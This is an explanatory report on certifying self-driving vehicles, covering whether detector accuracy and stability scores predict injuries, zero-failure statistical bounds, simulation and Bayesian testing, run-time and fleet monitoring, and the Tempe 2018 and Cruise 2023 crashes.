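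A House panel advanced the proposal by only 12 votes to 11, according to *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* (Briceno, 2026). By June, the committee responsible for vehicle safety had not reached bipartisan agreement on it, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). The committee's leaders hoped to include it in a larger transportation package.

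A separate bill meant to form part of that package, the BUILD America 250 Act, passed another House committee 62 to 2 in May. It covers commercial vehicles such as trucks and buses, and would require manufacturers to show through a safety case that these vehicles drive at least as safely as human-driven ones. It would also require a human operator on board vehicles that mainly carry children. Campaigners were still urging Democrats to abandon the transportation bill in mid-November (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*).

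The US Department of Transportation has also promised the first federal safety standards for automated vehicle competency, in *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* (September 2026). These standards could set a minimum for driving behaviour.

The SELF DRIVE Act would leave the decision to release a vehicle with its maker. The maker would have to show its safety case to NHTSA only on request, and the bill does not require the agency to approve it. Smart Cities Dive reported that at a hearing on the draft, Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, called the lack of routine submission "problematic". NHTSA might therefore read a safety case for the first time after a crash.

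## Do accuracy and stability scores predict harm to people?

A certificate based on recall or on a stability proof protects people only if networks with better scores injure fewer of them. Supporters of such certificates tend to assume this, but people who start by identifying hazards, or who judge systems by how they have performed on the road, doubt it.

### Two detectors with the same score

Suppose two detectors each process ten images a second and miss the person in 1 percent of the images that show one. Detector A's misses are independent of each other, so the probability that it misses someone in five particular images in a row is 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰. Even if a person were always in view, such a run would occur only about four times in a million hours. Detector B finds everyone except people pushing a bicycle, who appear in 1 percent of those images and whom it misses every time.

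If a person steps out 15 metres ahead of the Hamburg shuttle at 30 km/h, the shuttle can miss them nine times in a row and still stop in time, but after ten misses it hits them. Suppose a fleet of ten shuttles has to brake for someone 400 times a year, and compare two detectors that both have a recall of 99 percent. Detector A misses people at random, so the probability of a collision is 10⁻²⁰ each time, which is practically zero. Detector B misses everyone who is pushing a bicycle, so if that is one person in 100, the fleet hits about four people a year. A test on 10,000 random images could not distinguish the two detectors.

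A stability test might even rank the two detectors in the wrong order. Detector A sometimes changes its answer between successive images of the same person, even though the images differ very little. For many of the images detector A gets right, a verifier would probably find a similar image in which it misses the person. Detector B gives the same answer throughout, so it could have the higher certified recall, which is the share of people a network finds under every permitted perturbation.

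### Errors per image and failures per hour

In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) compared the error rates of image classifiers with safety integrity levels, which several industries use as approximate limits on failures per hour. At the time, the best classifiers correctly labeled somewhat under 90 percent of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection. A classifier that processes ten images a second would need to be 99.999997 percent accurate to meet aviation's loosest numerical limit, one failure in 1,000 hours. The loosest limit for cars is a thousand times stricter. Lohn concluded that AI's main problem was reliability rather than testing.

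The classifiers have improved since 2020, but the comparison also counts every misread image as a failure. With someone always in view, detector A would misread 360 images an hour, which is 360,000 times aviation's loosest limit, even though it is practically harmless. Lohn points out that the limits apply to whole functions, and that engineers can build a reliable system from less reliable parts. Under the car industry's rules, two independent level B components can together satisfy level D. A shuttle also becomes more reliable by processing many images of the same person, provided its errors are independent.

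### Deriving a recall target from a safety limit

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, starts from the safety limit and works down to the network. Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center for the contractor KBR, uses the example of a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. The calculation goes as follows:

1. A missing warning counts as a minor hazard, because the pilot should see the sign anyway. Aviation guidance allows a failure of this severity once in 1,000 flight hours.
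2. An earlier safety analysis gave missed signs a budget of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Halving it, because an average flight passes two such signs, leaves 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one failure in 5,000.
3. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, and the network must find the sign from up to 85 metres away. Allowing for three seconds of pilot reaction and for braking, there is time for 12 images.
4. The software issues a warning if the network finds the sign in at least 6 of the 12 images. The warning therefore fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more.
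5. If the network misses the sign in each image with an independent probability *p*, then

*P*(no warning) = Σ C(12, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, for *i* = 7 to 12.

C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. With *p* = 0.1, the term for seven misses is 792 × 10⁻⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. The term for eight misses is 495 × 10⁻⁸ × 0.9⁴, or about 0.3 × 10⁻⁵, and the terms for nine to twelve misses are negligible. The total is 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit. The network would reach the limit at a miss rate of about 12.4 percent, so Pai sets the target at 10 percent to leave a margin.

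A recall of 90 percent is therefore enough for a system that may fail only once in 5,000 times. Pai also calculates that a tester needs 26,393 independent images to estimate the miss rate to within 1.2 percentage points, with at most a 0.1 percent chance of a larger error. That margin is half the gap between 10 and 12.4 percent.

Step 5 is the weak point because it assumes that the 12 images are independent. They come from one video of one sign, and Pai concedes that they are not independent, but argues that the assumption is acceptable for setting a target as long as testers verify the finished system on realistic sequences. Suppose, though, that a network misses one sign in ten in every image, perhaps because that sign is faded, and finds the other nine in every image. Its recall is 90 percent, as required, but the warning fails at 10 percent of signs, which is 500 times the limit.

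Meeting the recall target therefore doesn't guarantee meeting the safety limit. Pai's requirements also include the limit, which a tester can check by counting signs instead of images. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the system misses fewer than one sign in 5,000 would take about 15,000 independent encounters without a miss. The limit would be much stricter for a driverless shuttle, where a miss could kill someone. The calculation leaves out false alarms, which Pai intends to add later.

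### Errors that change the vehicle's path

Missing a person who is stepping onto the crossing lowers recall as much as missing one who is walking away on the far pavement. A developer can instead weight each error by how much it changes the planned path. To measure this, the developer runs the planner twice on the same scene, once with the detector's output and once with the correct labels. An error that leaves the path unchanged gets no weight, while missing a person the planner would have braked for gets a large weight.

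*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) cites a related approach by Farid and colleagues, who tested whether a monitor could spot the wrong predictions of other people's movements that mattered for the vehicle's task. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) makes a simpler distinction for traffic lights, treating reading red as green as safety-critical and all other mistakes as affecting only performance. This is a little too simple, since a car that reads green as red may brake hard in front of another.

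Weighting detection errors by how much they change the planned path works only as well as the planner does. If the planner ignores people who cross away from a marked crossing, its path will be the same whether or not the detector finds them, so the method would give no weight to the most dangerous misses.

Another common shortcut is to treat images as dangerous if they look unlike the training data. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, object that some unfamiliar images are harmless and some familiar ones are dangerous. They also explain why it is hard to turn "do not hit a person" into a rule for a camera. A factory robot can measure the distance to the nearest object with a laser and stop if that distance is too short for it to brake. A car that did this would keep stopping in ordinary traffic, so it has to know which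 objects are people. For that it needs the network whose errors the rule was supposed to catch.

### Counting expected injuries

The most direct method is to estimate the injuries themselves. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) summarises the work of De Gelder and colleagues, who divide driving into classes of scenario and multiply the expected exposure, severity and controllability for each. They estimated exposure from recordings of experienced drivers on a set route, and severity and controllability from simulations. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes multiplying exposure, crash probability and consequences for each scenario in the operational design domain (ODD), then adding the results to get the total risk.

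Here is what that might look like for one shuttle with detector B over a year. All the inputs are invented.

| Scenario | Times a year | Probability of a collision | Probability of serious injury in a collision | Expected serious injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person steps out 15 m ahead | 40 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Child steps out 5 m ahead from behind a van | 4 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Shuttle brakes for a ghost with a car close behind | 20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
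| Total | | | | 0.29 |

A perfect detector would prevent the injuries in the first and third rows but leave 0.20 of the 0.29 expected injuries. Those are in the second row, and preventing them would require driving more slowly beside parked vans. A maker that spent its whole budget on recall would therefore address only the smaller part of the risk.

An authority can also set limits on the sum. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes a maximum rate for each level of severity, which no type of scenario may exceed. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) suggests measuring the severity of a collision by the change in speed on impact, which crash statistics link to a range of injuries.

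The injury estimate depends on its inputs. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* criticises de Gelder and colleagues for treating exposure as independent of the automated system. A shuttle that slows down early near the crossing will have fewer emergencies than the human drivers in the recordings, and one that hesitates may have more. The paper also calls their model of controllability and the validity of the simulations debatable. An estimate of 0.29 injuries a year could easily be several times too high or too low, whereas a recall of 99 percent may be accurate to a fraction of a percentage point. The injury estimate is still more useful for deciding whether to let the shuttle onto the street, because it concerns harm to people.

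### Passing scores in a simulated emergency brake

Borg and colleagues (2022) tested their simulated pedestrian brake both image by image and as a complete system, and found that results from the two kinds of test can differ. In 25 scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course, the brake always reacted at the first possible moment. The car still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios, and better detection would not have prevented either collision. In one, a pedestrian who started 20 metres ahead ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h, which hardly slowed before the impact. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away and the car slowed from 40 to 11 km/h before hitting them.

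But some of the detector's recorded errors were harmless. The tests counted a detection as false if the box the network drew around a person overlapped too little with the correct one. About half of the 330 false positives within 80 metres were children whom the network had found but outlined badly, so braking for them would have been right.

The "safety cage" is a second network that rejects objects unlike those in the training images, to prevent braking for objects that aren't there. It cut false positives from 330 to 23, but within 50 metres it raised the number of images with a missed person from 165 to 2,927. About 92 percent of the additional misses involved one figure, a male construction worker. The complete system missed him about 30 times as often as the woman in the same test. Even so, the overall miss rate within 50 metres was 3.2 percent, below the limit of 7 percent.

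One requirement was meant to limit misses in quick succession. With the safety cage, 2.3 percent of sequences of five images contained two or more misses. Borg and colleagues count this as a pass because their results table allows 3 percent, but their original requirement allows only 1 percent. If the misses had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.4 percent, so they were clearly clustered. The clustering is worse in operation because the brake no longer responds to an object once the safety cage has rejected it, so one mistaken rejection leads to an unbroken run of misses.

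In the simulator, the average scores passed even though the errors were concentrated on one person, and only the measure based on sequences gave a slight indication of the problem. This shows that detector B's pattern of errors can occur outside a thought experiment, but a simulator with eight human figures can't show how often it happens on real streets.

### What a failure log has to record

Records from real operation can hide the same problem if they lack detail. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that repeatedly decides whether to let an automated vehicle continue or to intervene. It can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. Salako and Muhammad show that if the log records only that the monitor failed, counting all failures alike can make an assessor far too confident, even though it might seem cautious.

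In the paper's example, the assessor starts out 90 percent sure that the monitor errs no more than about once in nine billion decisions, and wants to be 95 percent sure that it meets a somewhat looser limit. The calculation uses the most sceptical assumptions consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs. Ignoring the type of failure makes no difference as long as the monitor never fails. But if it fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions, an assessor who ignores the type needs roughly ten billion more correct decisions to regain the lost confidence, while one who takes it into account needs about ten trillion. If the assessor cannot rule out that good monitors practically never fail in one of the two ways, no amount of further evidence is enough.

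A record that a monitor missed a danger is stronger evidence against it than a record that it failed in some unspecified way. Suppose a good monitor occasionally raises a false alarm but almost never misses a danger. A single miss would then be a strong sign that a monitor isn't good, but readers can't identify a miss in a log that doesn't record types of failure.

Salako and Muhammad also drop the assumption that successive decisions are independent. A long run without failures then raises confidence only up to a point, after which confidence falls. The vehicle may have been driving in easy conditions the whole time, so the assessor learns little about how it handles hard ones.

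Even with better logs, if the monitor brakes and no accident follows, someone has to reconstruct whether the braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad also acknowledge that they have no calibrated way to convert a monitor's error rate into a rate of harm. An assessor would need data on exposure and severity to do that.

### Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018, at 9:58 p.m., a test vehicle controlled by Uber's automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had street lighting, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

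The system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the crash, but it never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to the investigators' findings as quoted by Bus & Motorcoach News. At 40 mph, a car travels about 100 metres in 5.6 seconds, and it can stop in 27 metres if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The system would have passed a test that measured only whether it detected an object.

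The system also kept changing its label for her, between "vehicle" and "other" for example. *Blind Spot*, a summary of the findings, explains that each new label reset the tracking, so the system lost the history of her movement and did not detect that she was walking into the car's path. At one point it planned to steer around her as if she were standing still. Smart Cities Dive reported that the system recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

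Full braking from 40 mph (64 km/h) for the last 1.2 seconds would have reduced the speed at impact to about 28 km/h. But Uber had disabled the system's emergency manoeuvres because they behaved erratically, and had switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking, according to Streetsblog USA. The car slowed only gradually. The safety driver, who was supposed to step in, was watching a video on a mobile device. Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of safety drivers per car from two to one, and the unit running the tests had no formal safety plan, Fortune (2019) reported.

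An accuracy test could have revealed the wrong labels if it had included enough people pushing bicycles at night. A stability test might have revealed that the labels changed too easily. That mattered because even a wrong label would have preserved the tracking history if it had stayed constant. Neither test would have covered the reset of that history, the disabled brakes or the lone safety driver. Analysts who asked how the car might fail to brake for someone outside a crossing would have had reason to look at all three.

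### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco, and a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, then ran over her. Luu, in notes on the report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, writes that the Cruise car stopped after hitting her, then started moving again with her trapped underneath. It dragged her 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

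Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the car had failed to detect the woman's location, had misjudged which part of the car had hit her and was wrong about its own position. Because of these errors, it drove on instead of making an emergency stop. The findings of both investigations are unfavorable to Cruise, although Cruise commissioned them and Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and General Motors (Smith, 2024).

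The second movement was a pullover manoeuvre, which is meant to make the street safer after a minor collision by clearing the lane. An ordinary recall test would have revealed little about its risk, because random street images show almost nobody lying under or against the vehicle, and a person under the car may not appear in a camera image at all. A stability proof would have had no such image to start from. Analysts using System-Theoretic Process Analysis would have asked when pulling over after a collision is dangerous, and one obvious answer is when someone is under the car.

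| Failure | Accuracy test | Stability proof | Hazard analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe: wrong, changing labels | Yes, with enough people pushing bicycles in the sample | Possibly | Could have asked for such tests |
| Tempe: new label erased the tracking history | No | No | Yes |
| Tempe: emergency braking disabled | No | No | Yes |
| Tempe: one inattentive safety driver | No | No | Yes |
| San Francisco: woman's position misjudged | Only with images of people on the ground beside the car | No | Yes |
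| San Francisco: car pulled over after the collision | No | No | Yes |

The last column relies on hindsight. "Yes" means that the method raises the right question, but an analyst could still have missed the answer. Two notorious crashes also cannot show how often a low score would have been a correct warning, because a network that fails a recall test may never reach the street. They do show that serious harm can occur despite good perception scores. *Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2022), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), takes a similar position and recommends that developers consider the reliability of each component as well as the whole system.

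### A study that would settle the question

The evidence so far consists of calculations, a simulation and two accidents. A direct answer would require comparing component scores from many systems with the near misses and injuries those systems later caused. Makers would have to run their detectors on the same test and publish recall, certified recall and the share of encounters with a dangerously long run of missed detections. They would also have to report near misses using a common definition, along with the distance driven and the type of street.

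Injuries alone would be too rare to test whether these scores predict harm. Waymo's cars had only seven pedestrian injury crashes in 271 million miles, and most fleets are far smaller. Near misses are more frequent, but researchers would first have to show that they predict injuries. The test would also be limited by the number of systems compared. With ten systems, the correlation between recall and harm would have to be stronger than about 0.63 to be unlikely to occur by chance.

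A strong correlation could also be misleading, because a company with a good detector probably also has a good planner and careful engineers. Researchers could control for this by comparing the same fleet before and after an update that changed only the detector. They could also replay recorded encounters in simulation with several detectors and a single planner, and count the collisions. If plain recall predicted harm as well as the measures based on whole encounters, authorities could rely on image tests, which are much cheaper. Otherwise, a shuttle's certificate would have to state how many people the shuttle fails to detect in time, regardless of how well its network scores on images.

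## Can rare failures be measured before release, and does the result last?

A certificate that states how many people the shuttle fails to detect in time must be based on data from encounters with people, which a small fleet collects slowly. Together, the ten shuttles in the earlier example have to brake for someone 400 times a year. Showing with 95 percent confidence that they fail in fewer than one encounter in 1,000 would take about 3,000 encounters without a failure, or seven and a half years. Measuring deaths takes far longer because they are much rarer than emergencies.

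### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a vehicle goes through *n* independent trials and has the same probability *p* of failing in each. The probability that it never fails is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*).

If *p* were ln(1/α)/*n* or higher, this probability would be at most α. A tester who sees no failures can therefore conclude, with confidence 1 − α, that

*p* < ln(1/α)/*n*.

For 95 percent confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is about 3, so the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Thirty perfect runs on a test track therefore show only that the shuttle fails in fewer than about 10 percent of such runs. For a failure rate per hour, *n* is the number of hours driven. The 95 percent confidence level means that a vehicle with a failure rate at or above the limit would pass the test at most 5 percent of the time, not that a vehicle that has passed has a 95 percent chance of being safe enough.

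*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that an example in ISO 21448, the standard for harm that occurs without a system fault, uses the same formula. The example uses a confidence of only 67 percent. Raising it to 99 percent would require more than four times the test distance.

The EU's indicative limit is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a system meets it requires 3/10⁻⁷, or about 30 million, hours of driving without a death. A fleet of 3,000 vehicles driving 15 hours a day would take about 670 days to drive that long, and ten shuttles each running 4,000 hours a year would take 750 years.

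Vehicles that are safer than the limit can also fail the test. A vehicle twice as safe as the limit has only a 22 percent chance of completing 30 million hours without a death, and one ten times as safe has a 74 percent chance. An authority could decide in advance to allow one death, but the test would then take 47 million hours. Betschinske and colleagues warn against extending a test after a failure until the numbers look acceptable, because this gives an unsafe vehicle extra chances to pass.

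### Hundreds of millions of miles

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study from 2016, applied this reasoning to American roads, where human drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The study imagined 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph:

| What the test must show, with 95 percent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) |
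| Rate known to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) |
| Rate below that of human drivers, if it is really 20 percent lower | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |

The last row allows a 20 percent chance that the test misses a real improvement. If the cars' death rate were only 5 percent lower than that of human drivers, it would take 215 billion miles of driving to show the difference.

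Fleets have grown since 2016, and Waymo's 271 million driverless miles almost equal the table's smallest figure for deaths. But at two million miles a week, driving 11 billion miles would still take more than a century. Kalra and Paddock also call their estimates optimistic because they assume the human death rate is known and fixed. That rate had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, so a vehicle that beats today's drivers might not beat the drivers on the road when the test ends.

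### Why Hoeffding's inequality needs so many more samples

Levy and Perl want to limit a network's failure probability to 10⁻⁹. If this limit applies to each input, the zero-failure bound at 99 percent confidence requires ln(100)/10⁻⁹, or about 4.6 billion, independent inputs without a failure. A computer that processes 1,000 images a second could check them in 53 days. gRoMA, their method for a whole class of images, instead uses Hoeffding's inequality, which requires ln(100)/(2*t*²), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, inputs for a margin *t* of 10⁻⁹ at the same confidence. The same computer would take 73 million years to check that many.

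Hoeffding's inequality must hold for every possible failure rate, including 50 percent, where the measured rate varies most from sample to sample. Its margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a margin ten times smaller takes 100 times as many samples. The zero-failure bound needs only ten times as many samples for a limit ten times lower, because the measured rate varies very little when failures are rare.

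Testers should therefore count failures when they can. gRoMA averages estimated probabilities instead, so it can't directly use the bound that needs fewer inputs. Even 4.6 billion inputs would be hard to find, because they have to be independent. A million altered copies of each of 4,600 photographs would reach that total but would cover only 4,600 scenes.

### Simulation and rare-event sampling

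A simulator can produce dangerous situations much more often than they occur in traffic. A technique called importance sampling then corrects the result. Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens on one trip in 100,000, and the tester makes it happen on one in ten. Each crash that follows counts as 1/10,000 of a crash. If 1,000 simulated trips produce 20 crashes, the estimated rate is

20 × (1/10,000)/1,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per trip.

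Without this technique, the tester would have to simulate 500,000 trips to expect a single crash. However, the estimate depends on the figure of one in 100,000 being correct. If drivers cut in five times as often as that, the true crash rate is five times as high as the estimate, and running more simulations won't reveal the error.

Researchers at the University of Michigan used importance sampling to test Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*). They first checked their simulated human drivers against Michigan crash records. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 for real drivers. Autoware crashed 3.01 times per *thousand* miles, about 1,000 times as often. In separate tests of 14 driving skills, it failed eight.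 It never hit anyone on a crosswalk, but it hit the pedestrian in 79 percent of the cases where someone crossed elsewhere. The researchers also found in simulation that Autoware stopped unexpectedly at some roundabouts, and its developers then fixed the problem.

The match between 2.93 and 3.00 is good evidence that the simulated drivers crash about as often as real ones when they meet each other, but weaker evidence about how people behave around a driverless vehicle that brakes for no visible reason. Perception is another gap. An earlier study with the same simulation platform, *TeraSim* (2025), gave Autoware's planner perfect information about its surroundings and measured 4.16 crashes per thousand miles. That figure therefore excludes crashes caused by perception failures, such as a detector never finding people pushing bicycles.

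These gaps hardly matter for Autoware, which would still be far more dangerous than a human driver even if the simulator were wrong by a factor of 100. But if a vehicle's simulated crash rate were 20 percent below the human rate, a modest error in the simulator could reverse the result. Simulation is therefore much more convincing as evidence for rejecting a system than for approving one.

The simulated crashes also have to unfold realistically. Drivers brake and swerve in various ways before real collisions. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes a simulator that uses records of real crashes to reproduce this behavior. If simulated drivers hit people without braking first, the tester would probably overestimate the injuries.

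Many developers test selected dangerous scenarios instead of simulating whole trips. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) object that there is no sound rule for when to stop, and that completing a list of scenarios doesn't show how much risk remains. Finding more faults may not reduce the risk much either. They cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60 percent of the faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years on average. Fixing 100 such faults prevents one failure in 50 years, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents ten over the same period.

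Common faults tend to show up in ordinary driving. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that over 90 percent of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Testing only extreme situations could miss the faults that injure the most people.

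### Near misses as stand-ins for crashes

*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) puts the probability of a crash in one time step of driving between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶. At the lower end, a billion time steps contain one crash on average, and a rate estimated from them has a standard error as large as the rate itself. Near misses are far more common, so a tester might record the shortest time to collision in each hour of driving, fit a curve to the lowest values and extend it to zero, where a crash occurs.

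Extreme value analysis estimates how often vehicles crash from how close they come to crashing. Betschinske and colleagues report that Åsljung and colleagues used it to estimate collision rates that agreed with traffic statistics, after much less driving than the zero-failure bound requires. However, the estimates depended heavily on how they measured closeness to a crash, and there is no agreed way to choose that measure.

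The method also assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses, which is plausible if the planner habitually leaves too little room but fails if the detector finds everyone except people pushing bicycles. In that case, the shuttle would brake in good time for everyone else and record few near misses, then hit someone pushing a bicycle without slowing down. *Simulating the Unseen* proposes adding simulated variations of near misses to the data, which might reveal the detector's flaw if the simulator reproduced it.

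### Counting what the assessor already knows

Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out what an assessor knows about a vehicle before its first mile. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) includes this knowledge by using Bayesian statistics, which starts with a degree of belief and updates it as evidence arrives.

Earlier evidence, such as checks of a simple backup system that can stop the car, might make an assessor 90 percent confident that the vehicle is 100 times safer than human drivers. If the assessor cautiously assumes that the vehicle is otherwise slightly worse than human drivers, the odds in its favour are 9 to 1. Reaching 95 percent confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, and 69 million miles without a death would be enough. The safer vehicle would have a 99 percent chance of such a record and the worse one a 47 percent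 chance, so the odds would rise to 9 × 0.99/0.47, or about 19 to 1.

That is a quarter of RAND's 275 million miles. An assessor who starts out only 10 percent confident needs 476 million. Deaths during the test also remove the advantage of starting out confident. If 43 people died, the confident assessor would need 79 billion miles to claim a death rate 20 percent below that of human drivers, while someone starting with a neutral belief would need 6.4 billion.

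The starting belief therefore matters as much as the driving. A maker allowed to choose its own could shorten the test by being optimistic. For a simple backup system, experience with similar systems may justify a starting belief of 90 percent. But Betschinske and colleagues found no standard way to turn expert knowledge into such a number, and they recommend a neutral starting point until there is one.

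### Redundant channels and independence

A shuttle with a camera and a lidar might need only one of the two sensors to detect a person. If each sensor misses a person in one of every 10,000 encounters, and the misses are independent, both miss the same person once in 100 million encounters. Showing that each sensor's miss rate is no higher than one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 encounters without a miss, while showing directly that the pair's rate is no higher than one in 100 million would take about 300 million.

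But fog can hide a person from both sensors. If only 1 percent of the camera's misses have a cause that also makes the lidar miss the person, the pair fails about once in a million encounters, 100 times as often as calculated. Checking for independence in ordinary traffic takes as much driving as the method was supposed to save. To show that the lidar misses fewer than one in 10,000 of the people whom the camera misses, a tester needs 30,000 camera misses, which take 300 million encounters to collect. Engineers can look for common causes on a test track, but they will find only the causes they think to test.

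A safer way to reduce test driving is to break a harm into steps. Suppose that when the shuttle brakes for something that isn't there, a car is close behind one time in 20, and one in five of those cases leads to a collision. The shuttle can then brake falsely 100 times for every collision the limit allows, so testers need only a hundredth of the driving to check that it meets the limit. Both fractions have to be right for this shuttle and its streets, since a shuttle that brakes harder will be hit more often.

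Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce test driving, including most of those above. They found that none was both widely accepted and fully worked out, and that none could completely replace driving in real traffic. The automotive supplier Continental, which would benefit from less test driving, funded the work, so the study's negative conclusion is more credible than a positive one would have been.

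According to *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), only large-scale deployment can establish how safe self-driving cars are, but the uncertainty beforehand is a reason not to allow it. The paper proposes basing the decision to deploy on a combination of testing, sound engineering and a good safety culture, and continuing to collect evidence afterwards.

### After a software update or a move to a new city

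These calculations all assume a constant failure rate, but Zhao and colleagues point out that software updates and changing surroundings can change that rate. Suppose the maker of the 3,000-vehicle fleet installs new software every month, and each version needs its own evidence. Each version would drive at most about 1.35 million hours. Even with no deaths, the maker could claim at 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 22 times the EU's figure.

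Discarding all the old evidence would usually be too strict, but keeping all of it would be reckless. The update that made Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses came after tens of millions of driverless miles. Zhao and colleagues' 2020 study calculates how much new driving is necessary when a vehicle that has completed 69 million miles without a death moves to a second city. The answer depends on how confident the assessor is that the vehicle will be at least as safe there:

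| Confidence that the vehicle is no less safe in the new city | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | None |
| 99 percent | 19 million |
| 80 percent | 170 million |

The same figures apply to a new software version. At 80 percent confidence, the vehicle needs more than twice as much driving in the second city as in the first, because the assessor had strong reasons to think it was very safe in the first city and has only a weaker belief that this carries over.

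Replaying old recordings through new software saves some driving. Betschinske and colleagues describe this as common practice, and consider it sound if the maker has validated the replay and changed only the software. If the camera has been replaced or moved, or traffic has changed over the years, the old recordings may no longer represent what the vehicle would receive. People in a recording also cannot react to the shuttle's new behaviour, so a replay can test whether the shuttle still detects a cyclist but not whether the cyclist would now swerve.

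An authority could require renewed approval after every change. It could repeat image tests, simulations and track tests within days or weeks, which would catch large deteriorations but not a rare new failure, for the reasons already given. Renewed approval also delays repairs. If Waymo had needed months of review before correcting its school-bus software, the faulty version would have stayed in use unless the cars were taken off the road. A reasonable compromise would let makers install urgent repairs immediately but restrict more tightly where the vehicles drive until the authority has reviewed the evidence.

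### Monitors in the vehicle

A run-time monitor checks the network while the vehicle is driving and triggers a safe response, such as slowing down. Ferreira and colleagues describe several situations the monitor has to recognise. A dog may run into the road when the network has learned no category for dogs. A damaged camera may add noise to the image. Pedestrians may wear winter coats when all the training images come from summer. A backup camera helps if the main one is damaged, but it doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar clothing because its images would show the same coats.

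A monitor that looks only for unfamiliar images would miss many errors on familiar ones. The best classifier Ferreira and colleagues cite mislabelled about 9 percent of ImageNet test photographs, although these came from the same source as its training images. The classifier's confidence score is a poor warning of error, since a network can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. Ferreira and colleagues therefore want testers to judge monitors by how many wrong outputs they catch, not by how well they recognise unfamiliar images.

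Even an accurate monitor can raise too many false alarms. Suppose people appear in a tenth of the shuttle's 36,000 images an hour, and the network misses 1 percent of them, or 36 an hour. A monitor that catches 90 percent of these misses leaves about four. If it also raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of the other images, that adds about 36 false alarms an hour. Braking at every alarm would make the shuttle useless and endanger the people behind it. Waiting for several alarms in a row would remove many false ones but leave less time to brake.

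Monitors can also make things worse, as the safety cage did in Borg and colleagues' simulated brake. Even a correct warning doesn't help if the response is wrong, as when the remote assistant gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin. An authority should therefore test the monitor together with the response it triggers. Salako and Muhammad mention simulation experiments by Terrosi and colleagues, who recorded runs without a monitor and then replayed them with it switched on. Comparing the two sets of runs shows which accidents the monitor prevents and whether it causes new ones, within the limits of the simulator.

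### Monitoring the fleet

In-service monitoring can reveal failures that no monitor in the vehicle recognises, but only after people have been exposed to them. Deaths are too rare to show quickly whether a fleet has become more dangerous. A fleet of 3,000 vehicles at the EU's figure would have about 1.6 deaths a year, or about three if an update doubled the rate. But a fleet whose rate had not changed would also have three or more deaths in 23 percent of years, so one such year would be weak evidence of a change. The authority has to watch more frequent events, such as minor collisions, hard braking and illegal manoeuvres.

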